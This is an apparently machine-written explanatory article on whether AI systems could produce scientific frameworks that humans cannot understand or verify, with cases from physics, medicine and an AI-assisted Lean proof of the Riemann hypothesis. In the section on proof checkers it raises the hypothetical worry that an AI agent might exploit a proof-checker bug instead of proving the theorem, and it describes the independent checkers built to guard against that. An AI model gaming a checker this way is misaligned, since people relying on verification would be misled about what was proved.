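# AI-invented scientific frameworks that humans cannot understand or verify

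## What would it mean for a scientific framework to be beyond human understanding?

An AI system could in principle describe some part of the world in concepts of its own, state laws in those concepts, and use them to predict the results of experiments or prove theorems. The predictions and proofs could be right even if no person could follow the reasoning or say what the concepts meant. Philosophers, scientists and at least one science-fiction writer have discussed this possibility over the past 25 years, often with different things in mind. Some worry about machines whose workings nobody can see, some about results too long for anyone to read, and some about ideas that the human mind may be unable to grasp. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

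### Theories, frameworks and understanding

A theory is a set of claims that people use to explain and predict how some part of the world works. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, represents a gas as many moving particles that obey Newton's laws. A framework is broader than a theory. It includes the concepts, laws and methods that a field uses to describe what it studies and pose its problems, so it also determines what the field counts as a problem.

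In the eighteenth century, some chemists explained burning by the release of phlogiston, a supposed principle of inflammability, while Antoine Lavoisier explained it by the absorption of oxygen. The philosopher Henk de Regt (2019), in *From Explanation to Understanding*, follows his colleague Hasok Chang in pointing out that the two sides also disagreed about what chemistry should explain. Phlogiston chemists thought it should deal with meteorology and nutrition, while Lavoisier's side wanted a theory of heat and changes of state. Some chemists also regarded weight as a changeable property of a substance rather than a measure of how much matter it contains. They therefore didn't think phlogiston was refuted by the fact that metals gain weight when they turn to calx (roughly, when they rust or burn to powder), although in hindsight it seems to be.

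Understanding is harder to define, and for decades many philosophers of science declined to try. Carl Hempel, who shaped the modern study of scientific explanation, held that whether an explanation is comprehensible depends on who receives it, and is therefore a matter for psychologists. De Regt's answer starts from scientific practice. Scientists can seldom explain a particular phenomenon by deduction from a theory alone. They have to build a model that connects the two, which takes judgement about what to leave out and which approximations are harmless. To explain Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, physicists had to construct an "ideal gas" model that does not follow from the kinetic theory by itself. Scientists make such choices well only when they have a feel for the theory, and de Regt calls such a theory intelligible.

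He also offers a test, which *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) applies to fields from astrophysics to psychology. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without "performing exact calculations". For example, a river that stands high above the plain beside it is more likely to break out in a flood, and perhaps cut a new course, than one nearly level with its surroundings. Anyone who grasps that water takes the steeper slope can see this without solving an equation. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it from an intelligible theory and the explanation fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025), in setting out de Regt's view, notes that such understanding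 is different from the pleasant sense of having understood.

Passing de Regt's test is enough to make a theory intelligible, but he does not claim that every intelligible theory must pass it, so failing it does not show that a machine-made theory is beyond understanding. The result also depends on the skills and background of the people who take the test, so "unintelligible" always means "unintelligible to these people, now". In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of de Regt's 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, objected that just-so stories, explanations made up to fit the facts, also seem able to meet his conditions for understanding.

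De Regt's reply to Hempel shows that a theory must be intelligible to whoever builds models with it. If machines build the models, the theory has to suit the machines, and it could then be useful without any person grasping it intuitively.

Verifying a result means establishing that it is correct, whether or not anyone understands why. Medicine routinely relies on this kind of verification. Millions of people take the diabetes drug metformin, which has been in use for some 70 years, although researchers still do not fully know how it works. Verification is much harder in astronomy, but *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) argues that astronomers can establish that a machine-learning method is reliable without knowing its inner workings, provided that other methods give independent checks on its results. The argument depends mostly on those checks, because nobody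 can observe a black hole up close.

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every experiment in particle physics and the products of every chemical reaction. They argue that scientists would still want to understand how it made the predictions and to apply the ideas elsewhere. If a machine found the best possible material for storing energy, chemists could use it, but they would not understand it unless they could apply its principles to other problems. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) divides understanding further, separating comprehension, the ability to explain a claim along with its assumptions and limitations, from critical assessment, the ability to challenge the claim and reject it if necessary. A student who can recite a machine's theory might comprehend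 some of it without being able to assess it critically.

### Opaque models and opaque results

Much of the writing on AI and understanding concerns the insides of the machine. The vocabulary comes largely from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave two definitions:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge of its result.
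- A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to a person if it is impossible, given that person's nature, to know all those elements.

Humphreys defined essential opacity by what a person's nature rules out. He attributed it to most processes in computational science because they have too many steps, performed too fast, for any person or group to go through. Each step may be a sum that a child could do. His argument relies on what people can manage in practice, but a task can be unmanageable in practice without being ruled out by a person's nature.

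Humphreys's critics Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss suggested that a model's relation to the world would not change if mathematicians found new functions that solved its equations directly, without a simulation. Humphreys replied that something would change, because the opacity would disappear. If he is right, opacity is a property of the method used to reach a result, not of the result itself, so people who cannot retrace one method may still find another that they can.

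Later writers have added other sources of opacity. Doboszewski and Elder cite the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who considers climate models opaque because their builders do not fully know which features account for the models' successes and failures. Some software is a black box only because a company keeps it secret. These kinds of opacity all concern the model itself, and people may still be able to understand what it produces.

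A neural network with millions of parameters that people cannot interpret could still output a short, readable formula. The machines that Krenn and colleagues mention as having rediscovered equations of motion come close to this, although the people who built them knew what they were looking for. AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, also produces readable results by an obscure process. Krenn and colleagues described it in 2022 as a black box and an oracle, but biologists know how to read the protein structures it produces.

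In the less familiar reverse case, people can understand how a program works but lack a way to see the pattern in its output. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Humphreys quotes, imagined a program that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The programmers would know the laws it applies, but its output would be "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would find in it the properties that matter, such as turbulence or temperature. Examining the program would not show them how. For water, physicists already have the concept of temperature from elsewhere, but Humphreys observed that some simulations generate large-scale patterns for which scientists have to introduce new descriptions.

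### From assisted to automated science

Humphreys called the present arrangement, in which people do science partly with machines, the hybrid scenario. Its theories and displays are a compromise between what suits the computers and what suits their human users. In the automated scenario, machines do all of the science, and nothing has to be adapted for human readers. He found the automated scenario more interesting but confined himself to the hybrid one, which he expected in the near term.

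The hybrid scenario creates what Humphreys called the anthropocentric predicament, the question of how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities. Philosophers had long asked how people can know the world from a human standpoint, but they could assume that the representations between people and the world fitted human minds. In a footnote, Humphreys also raised the idea of non-human conceptual categories and asked how far people could understand them. The footnote is closer to the idea of a machine-made framework than most of the article, which is about long computations.

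Ted Chiang had already imagined science beyond human understanding in "Catching crumbs from the table" (Chiang, 2000), a one-page story for the journal *Nature*. (He renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science" in his 2002 collection, according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*.) The story is an imaginary editorial from a time when no one has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. Frontier research is done by "metahumans", people whose minds were transformed by gene therapy before birth and who share findings by direct neural transfer. Journals print second-hand accounts in human language, which baffle even brilliant readers.

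Human scientists have turned to interpretation. They decipher metahuman papers, take metahuman devices apart, and observe metahuman laboratories from a distance. One group studies neutrinos from a collider under the Gobi Desert with a portable detector, itself a metahuman device that works on principles nobody has managed to explain. The editorial is oddly cheerful, with some reason, since experiments have confirmed one reading of decade-old papers on genetics. Chiang's superior minds are not machines, and the medium is part of the barrier for ordinary people, whose brains cannot receive the neural transfer.

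The philosopher Brandon Boesch presents Humphreys's two scenarios to general readers in his *Aeon* essay *More-than-human science* (2025). He places current science at an advanced hybrid stage, in which people still make the decisions. In an automated science, he suggests, AI systems might pursue questions that human scientists have no motive to ask, and might gain knowledge that human brains cannot understand. A framework could therefore become remote from people because it answers questions they never had, even if it is not especially difficult. The prospect troubles Boesch less than one might expect, because he finds much of science's value in thinking and discovering, as Morningside University's *Dr. Brandon Boesch Publishes Essay on AI in Science in Aeon Magazine* reports.

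In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter warns that AI-generated knowledge could become incompatible with human understanding, because AI systems may express it in concepts that do not correspond to human ones or communicate it in ways that suit other AI systems. He separates this from the problem of seeing inside neural networks. Carter starts with chess, where players trust engines whose moves they cannot always understand. A chess engine has to follow the rules of the game, but a powerful scientific system could change the concepts people use to describe the world, as happened in the revolutions that the historian Thomas Kuhn described. Carter proposes a "translation layer", software that explains machine findings to human researchers.

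Carter also holds that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret, but this fits poorly with his own examples of metformin and chess engines, which players use every day. He does say that legibility is a matter of degree, and on a generous reading he means only that doctors must know what to prescribe, to whom and in what dose. Trials can supply that knowledge, which is much less than understanding.

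### Three grades of difficulty

Carter's word covers several conditions that call for different responses. A result may be *undigested*, meaning that people have the concepts but the result is too long or too new for anyone to have worked through it. It may be *unfamiliar*, using concepts that people lack but could learn. Or it may be *unreachable*, meaning that no human could ever grasp it, which philosophers discuss as cognitive closure. Whether people can verify the result is a further question in each case.

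An undigested result can be as secure as anything in science. The Riemann hypothesis was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics until a proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has checked it, and mathematicians accepted it before anyone had read it. Undigested results that have not been verified are common, since any long manuscript is one on the day it appears. They become a problem when there are too many to read. Carter cites a short story by Steven Peck in which AI systems produce eight million papers a day, more than people could absorb even if every concept were familiar.

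Krenn and colleagues describe a verified result that was at first unfamiliar. A computer search for new experiments in quantum optics found a design that produced considerably more entanglement, a quantum correlation between particles, than the researchers expected. The computation gave them the amount, but they had to work out the reason themselves, which led them to a new concept of how to generate entanglement. Lavoisier's chemistry is an example of a framework that was both unfamiliar and unverified. It required phlogiston chemists to think about composition and weight in a new way, and according to Chang's comparison, which de Regt reports, the evidence at the end of the eighteenth century gave no clear reason to prefer either side. Lavoisier had correctly predicted that burning hydrogen would produce water, but his opponents had a defensible explanation for that too.

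Nobody has a real example of a result that people have verified but could never understand. The neutrino detector in Chiang's story is a fictional example, if its principles are truly beyond human understanding and not just unexplained so far. Even then, a working detector would confirm only that it detects neutrinos, not that the theory behind it is correct. Chess engines are at most a partial example. They win, and their best moves can defy explanation, but Carter also reports that top grandmasters, who study engine lines extensively, are stronger than any earlier generation, so people can understand at least some of what the engines do.

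Unfamiliar and unreachable results are hard to tell apart because in both cases nobody understands them yet. De Regt's test can show that people have come to understand a theory, but not that they never will, and a long record of failure would be consistent with either. Calling a framework unreachable therefore requires an argument about the limits of human minds, as well as evidence that people have tried and failed to understand it.

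The remaining combination, a result that people can neither reach nor verify, has no example and could hardly have one, because people could not tell such a theory from elaborate nonsense. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that holds every possible fact, but its readers cannot use the facts because it also holds all possible nonsense.

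## Has AI produced such a framework yet?

No published case shows an AI-invented framework that humans cannot understand or verify. Researchers have trained networks that predict well for reasons nobody can fully state, and they have written programs whose designs took experts months to work out. But wherever people have studied such a case closely, they have made progress in understanding it. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports the view of Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen whose software has produced some of the strangest designs. He expects computers to produce, in the "probably near future", physics solutions that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", although he thinks other tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

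In the closest cases, people sometimes failed to understand the model and sometimes failed to understand what it produced. In one case, they seem to have failed to understand the concepts themselves.

### Variables for a double pendulum

That case comes from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Columbia University. Physical laws relate state variables, the quantities that together determine a system's condition at a given moment. Physicists needed concepts such as temperature and pressure before they could write down the laws of thermodynamics. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021; published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2022), Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to find such variables from video alone, without telling the software what to measure.

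They collected videos of nine systems, including a pendulum, a lava lamp and a fire. Each colour frame of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, nearly all of them irrelevant to the motion. The first network takes two consecutive frames, because one frame cannot show speed, compresses them into a shorter list of numbers, and predicts the next two frames from that list. If the predictions are good, the list must contain whatever matters about the motion, but it is still much longer than necessary.

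The next step is to estimate how many independent quantities each list contains. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. If the points lie along a curve, doubling the distance *r* from one of them roughly doubles the number of neighbours within that distance. If they lie on a surface, the number roughly quadruples. In general, the count grows in proportion to *r*^*d*, where *d* is the smallest number of variables that can describe the system. A second network then compresses each list to *d* numbers, which the team called neural state variables.

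Physicists describe a double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another, with four variables: the angle and angular velocity of each arm. The software estimated 4.7, which Lipson considered close enough, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). Ordinary rounding would give five. Chen and his colleagues instead rounded to the nearest even number, four, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs. The rule is sensible, but the researchers supplied it from their own knowledge of physics.

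Two of the four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. They still trusted the set because it gave good predictions. Each time they restarted the program, it produced the same number of variables but a different set. Columbia Engineering, which used the phrase "Alternative Physics" in its headline, took this as a sign that there are alternative ways to describe the universe.

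The evidence for alternative physics is weaker than that suggests. Chen and his colleagues also trained a small extra network to recover the familiar quantities from the four variables. It estimated both angles to within about ten degrees, along with the speeds and the energy, so the variables did carry the familiar information in a scrambled form. This is expected, because the two angles and two angular velocities completely fix a double pendulum's state, and any other complete set of variables can only describe the same states in another way.

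Later work from Lipson's laboratory suggests that the variables were hard to read mostly because of how the researchers trained the first network. Nothing in that training discouraged the variables from jumping abruptly while the pendulum moved smoothly. Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, added a penalty for rapid change and trained the network to predict the variables' own evolution, because the quantities physicists use tend to be smooth and obey simple equations. A formula-searching program could then express the new variables quite accurately in terms of the known angles and velocities. For the double pendulum, the best formula had a mean squared error of 0.007, compared with 0.26 for variables of the original kind, which no formula captured. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) likewise describes smoother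 and more orderly variables when the training includes such constraints.

This argument does not apply to fire, because nobody has a short list of known variables to compare against. The machine's results for fire are also less stable. Columbia Engineering reported 24 variables for the flames and eight each for the lava lamp and for an "air dancer", the inflatable figure that waves outside car dealers. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the estimates, the original approach gave about ten for the flames, five for the lava lamp and four for the air dancer, and their own gave about eight, five and four. The number of variables depends this much on the procedure, and the variables themselves change with every run, so the list is not yet a theory of fire. It also includes no laws that a person or another machine could read and apply to a new case.

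### Designs that looked wrong

Krenn's programs produce something more concrete, namely plans for experiments. His first, MELVIN, combined the components of quantum optics into new set-ups, which he and his colleagues needed days or weeks to understand, according to Live Science's *AI designs quantum physics experiments beyond what any human has conceived*. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, recount that Krenn's group built its successor, Theseus, with Henk de Regt's test of intelligibility in mind. Theseus represents an experiment as a graph of points and connecting lines and removes whatever the result does not need. When it solved a problem about creating entanglement between simple two-level quantum systems, the physicists saw at once why the solution worked and extended it to systems with more levels, which meant they had understood it by de Regt's standard.

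The designs were readable but still surprised people. In entanglement swapping, physicists entangle two particles that have never interacted, and the standard method dates to a 1993 proposal by Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues. One of Krenn's students used the software to look for the best method and got something that looked nothing like Zeilinger's. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. The design was simpler than Zeilinger's and used ideas from multiphoton interference, a separate area of optics. A mathematical analysis supported it, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported building the experiment and getting the predicted result.

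The more famous example is the design of gravitational-wave detectors. The LIGO observatories detect gravitational waves by sending laser light along two four-kilometre arms and measuring tiny differences in the arms' lengths. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) describes a computer search for better layouts. The search started from a large grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable numbers, such as distances, laser powers and the share of light that each mirror lets through. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so the program could change the layout just by adjusting these numbers. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, it had found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors. The researchers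 had already tuned Voyager's settings for each target, so a winning design needed a better layout as well as better settings. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was on average about four times as sensitive as Voyager. All of these comparisons come from simulations.

Rana Adhikari, who had led the optimisation of LIGO's design in the mid-2000s, told Quanta Magazine that the early outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". They had no symmetry and far too many parts. Even after the team cleaned them up, one design looked ridiculous to him, and it took months to understand. The program had added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before it reaches the detector. Adhikari's team concluded that the ring probably exploits a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

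The team simplified three designs far enough to explain them in detail. In the design for supernovae, light pushes on ten-gram mirrors, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding comparatively little noise. The physicists recognised this as a new generalisation of the "optical spring", an effect they already knew. The design for neutron-star mergers was the least intuitive, and the team accepted half the sensitivity to simplify it.

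Adhikari and his colleagues have explained some of the AI's designs, although the German magazine Spektrum introduced the story with the claim that nobody grasps why the AI's solution works (the article is titled *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht*, "AI designs experiments that no human understands any more"). The claim may still be true of some of the other designs, which the team published in an online "zoo" partly so that other physicists could look for new tricks in them. There is good reason to expect that people could eventually understand those too, because the program tested every candidate in a simulator that physicists had built from known optics and mechanics. It could combine known effects in ways that nobody had thought of, but it could not introduce a new law.

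A result can also be readable but lack an explanation. The physicist Kyle Cranmer and his collaborators used machine learning to find a formula for the density of clumps of dark matter, and it fits the data better than the formula people had devised. Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that it is "lacking the story about how you get there". Physicists know what every symbol stands for but not why the formula holds, though scientists had the same trouble with plenty of formulas found without AI.

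### A network that told men's eyes from women's

The best-known example from medicine dates from 2018. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, by Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google, reported a network that could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it could tell which was which about 97 per cent of the time. Eye doctors could not do this, and most did not know that such photographs differed by sex.

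In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network to tell male eyes from female eyes and studied pictures of the regions it relied on. They used these pictures to form 14 hypotheses about how male and female eyes differ, then tested the hypotheses on two new sets of images. The tests supported five. Men's eyes had, for example, longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the point where the optic nerve enters. Ophthalmologists who had been guessing at chance level did much better once the researchers taught them these signs. Such networks may also use other differences, so the model remains partly opaque. But its output is understandable, because "male" and "female" are familiar concepts, and doctors can learn to look for the cues found so far.

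### The alien space of science

Some researchers are now looking for ideas that people would be unlikely to have. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for research directions that make sense given existing knowledge but that no existing group of researchers is well placed to propose. An idea that is alien in this sense can still look obvious once someone has stated it.

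Their method starts from 16,068 papers about large language models, which they break down into 273 recurring "idea atoms", each a technique or mechanism that appears in many papers. One model learns which atoms tend to occur together in a paper, and its score measures *coherence*. Another learns which atoms belong together in the work of individual authors, and its score measures *availability*, meaning how close a combination lies to what some community of authors already does. The system then ranks combinations of three atoms by

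F = (1 − β)C + βU

where C is coherence, U is unavailability (both put on a common scale), and β sets how far the search moves away from what researchers would think of anyway. If β is too high, the combinations stop making sense.

To test the scores, Artiles and colleagues trained the models only on papers from before 2025 and checked whether the highest-ranked combinations appeared in papers from 2025. When ranked by coherence alone, the top 10,000 of about 1.1 million combinations included 762 of the 2,424 that appeared that year, nearly 36 times as many as expected by chance. Most of those 762 had already appeared in earlier papers. Of the 1,411 combinations that were strictly new, ranking by coherence alone placed 29 in the top 10,000. Adding a moderate weight on unavailability raised this to 40, which is a little over three times the chance rate but under 3 per cent of the new combinations.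 In a small blind comparison, human experts rated the alien sampler's ideas as highly as those of Claude Opus 4.7, a language model working from the same atoms. The alien sampler had a clearer advantage in variety. By a standard measure of diversity, its ideas amounted to 225 distinct ones, while the 300 that Claude produced in separate sessions amounted to about 57.

This work was not meant to produce ideas that people cannot follow, and it is unlikely to, because the system only recombines concepts already in the literature. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of machine: a "cultural alien" produces unfamiliar ideas, while a "cognitive" alien would produce ideas beyond human reach. Only the first kind exists so far. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes a similar distinction and classes the ideas that Artiles and colleagues look for as unfamiliar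 but within human reach.

### Can machine learning change the concepts of a science?

A framework that humans could not learn would at least have to be new, and philosophers disagree about whether machine learning can produce new frameworks. The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams wrote of machines that "we see no mechanism by which they could create a Kuhnian revolution". Champion's *Strong Novelty Regained* examines two more recent versions of this doubt. Emanuele Ratti, writing about molecular biology and genomics, argues that machine learning cannot change a field's basic concepts, because biologists need those concepts either to label the examples a program learns from or to interpret the groups it finds by itself. Florian Boge allows that deep learning might prompt a radical shift, but he thinks that where there is little theory to guide interpretation, it would take the "right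 set of geniuses" to see what the network had found.

Champion replies that labelling something is far from understanding it. A network that predicts where an earthquake's aftershocks will strike has to learn from examples labelled as aftershocks, but seismologists want to know how aftershocks relate to the main shock, which the labels don't explain. Particle physicists can supply even less theory by labelling events only as "background" or "anomaly" and then searching the anomalies for new kinds of particle. She also objects to judging the machine on its own, because people and machines usually make discoveries together.

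Her replies seem right, since a crude starting concept can lead to a better one, but they support a kind of novelty that people share in. If researchers have to interpret what a network has learned before it changes their science, they learn the resulting concept too. Present practice therefore filters out frameworks that nobody can understand, whether or not a machine could produce one. This filter would disappear in Humphreys's automated scenario.

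In *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful than Anderson and Abrahams, and they too expect revolutionary theories that people can understand. They point out that a machine can propose an intelligible theory without revealing its inner workings, just as scientists don't submit brain measurements with their papers. They add that people accept a new concept only if it refers to older ones or modifies them, as Einstein's space-time did with space and time. This describes how human science takes in new ideas, but a community of machines would not have to work the same way.

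### The claims of 2026

The strongest recent candidates come from mathematics. *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems* (Landymore, 2026) reported in September that mathematicians were still unpacking OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that govern fluid flow, because the proof was nearly incomprehensible. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. Mathematicians had posed both problems and knew exactly what the answers meant, but they found the proofs hard to understand. Proofs that hard may well contain new concepts, and mathematicians will not know until they have worked through them. But a few weeks or months of difficulty is normal for a long proof, and is very weak evidence that no one could ever learn its ideas.

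In physics, discussion of incomprehensible AI theories has mostly stayed hypothetical. Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, a feature in *Physics World*, asks what would happen if AI produced answers that physicists cannot or do not understand. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, makes large claims for AI's role across the sciences and argues that people no longer necessarily supply the main knowledge and creative ideas behind a discovery. Yet the achievements he singles out at the start are theorem proving, the discovery of algorithms and the prediction of protein structures. AlphaFold, which predicts the protein structures, is opaque, but biologists can read its output. A machine could do all three tasks better than any human without giving any science a new set of concepts.

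## How did mathematicians accept a proof that nobody had read?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, he wrote a four-page note instead of a paper, and admitted in it that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A day later the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library declared the proof correct.

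The announcement prompted Ravi Vakil of Stanford to post, within hours, a 940-page draft proof of the same result, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that Vakil released it a year ahead of schedule, after the mathematician Brian Conrad had spent months on it. Some eight hours later, Vakil reported that readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo's proof was less secure after months of expert reading than Alpöge's was after a day of computer checks.

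### The hypothesis and the main idea

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers and takes complex numbers as its inputs. Some of the function's zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, are easy to find, such as −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, so they all lie on one vertical line. Each of these other zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes, and the further right a zero lies, the bigger its ripple. If they are all on the line, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. Alpöge also proved the corresponding statement for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, which govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

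The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a related hypothesis. That method limits how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting a zero that occurs *m* times as *m* zeros. So if someone can build a polynomial that vanishes *m* times at each of the *N* solutions, then *mN* is at most *d*. This means *N* is at most *d*/*m*, so for a given *d*, a larger *m* gives a tighter limit on the number of solutions.

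Vanishing several times at a point has no obvious counterpart over the ordinary whole numbers. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. The proof uses a surprisingly long chain, whose length grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum that runs up to a million needs around a thousand lifts.

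*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the code, explains how the rest follows. The chains, together with a great deal of other number theory, limit how far a certain weighted sum over primes can rise above its expected value. At every point *x* of certain long intervals, the excess is at most about *x*^(1/2 + *δ*), where *δ* can be as small as one likes. A zero with real part 0.6 would make the sum swing above and below its expected value by roughly *x*^0.6, which exceeds this bound for large *x*. An upper bound is enough because the swings go both ways. The same reasoning rules out every zero to the right of the line, and since the zeros are symmetric about the line, there are none to the left either. Specialists understand these last steps well, and nearly all the difficulty is in establishing the bound.

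### What a proof assistant does

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined proof in a way that explains why a machine can check one. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates his definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement *B* that follows from two earlier entries, *A* and "*A* implies *B*". A person or a program can check such a list just by comparing strings of symbols, without knowing what they mean.

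Lean's logic is richer than Hilbert's, but the principle is the same. A small program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed set of rules. The kernel should reject a bad proof wherever it came from, even if the much larger body of software that people and AI systems use to write proofs is full of errors. Verifying the proof therefore doesn't require tracing how Claude arrived at the argument, which nobody can do.

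Even when a proof passes the kernel, people can be mistaken about what it proves. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof of this kind, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The first is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean. Buzzard illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is 3 or more. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would process it without reporting an error, though no one could prove it.

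People had settled the formal wording of the Riemann hypothesis in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the statement, which fits on a line or two. It means that if zeta of *s* is zero, and *s* is neither 1 (where the function has no ordinary value) nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

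Buzzard's other questions are for machines. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the joint declaration of 21 November, the answers run as follows:

- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people had compiled it without errors, and they all obtained the same raw proof.
- **Does it prove the right statement?** A long program could quietly redefine a term. Volunteers therefore put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independently written tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly that one.
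- **Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?** Lean's own kernel accepted the proof, and so did several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of these checks. He found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The exported proof fills about 62 gigabytes, but the fastest checker checked it in just over three minutes, and anyone whose computer has enough memory can repeat the run. Two of the checkers bundled with Lean could not at first handle one kind of definition in the proof, but an updated version of one of them could. Not everyone made up their mind in a day. Maier notes that Buzzard was still waiting for the official comparison tool to finish.

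### Who checks the checkers?

The number of checkers had grown that year because people had begun to doubt the kernel. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner recalls that the kernel had had very few serious bugs for many years. Then in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and the number found in Lean and other proof assistants briefly spiked. Some people also wondered whether an AI agent told to prove something difficult might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner calls this concern theoretical, and he has not seen an agent try it without being asked to.

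He answered it anyway with con-leche, a checker that has a mathematical proof of its own reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that anything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche cannot accept a contradiction. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but the software that compiles and runs it could still have bugs. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into a second programming language, Rust, where the same bugs are unlikely to occur.

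Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its consistency, under Breitner's supervision, so one of the programs that accepted Claude's Riemann proof was also Claude's work. That would have been a good reason for suspicion if con-leche had been the only checker. But Lean's official kernel had checked con-leche's consistency proof, and two other programs that don't depend on con-leche, nanoda and lean4lean, also accepted the Riemann proof. The result could be wrong only if all of these programs had flaws that let the same faulty proof pass, or if the logic they share were flawed, which the set-theoretic model makes very unlikely.

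That leaves the meaning of the statement, which only people can judge. In this case they have an unusually good cross-check. Maier reports that volunteers combined the proof with an earlier formalization to derive Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be and is known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. The inequality doesn't mention the zeta function, so if Mathlib's definition of that function had contained a subtle error, it would be very hard to explain how the proof still led to the correct classical result.

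People could be certain about the Riemann hypothesis because its statement is short and its terms are old, but other theorems are harder to vouch for. Buzzard points out that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, currently needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI systems were also producing their own libraries of definitions. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. People learn less from a successful check when the theorem relies more on concepts that a machine has defined.

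### From 17 million lines to 265 pages

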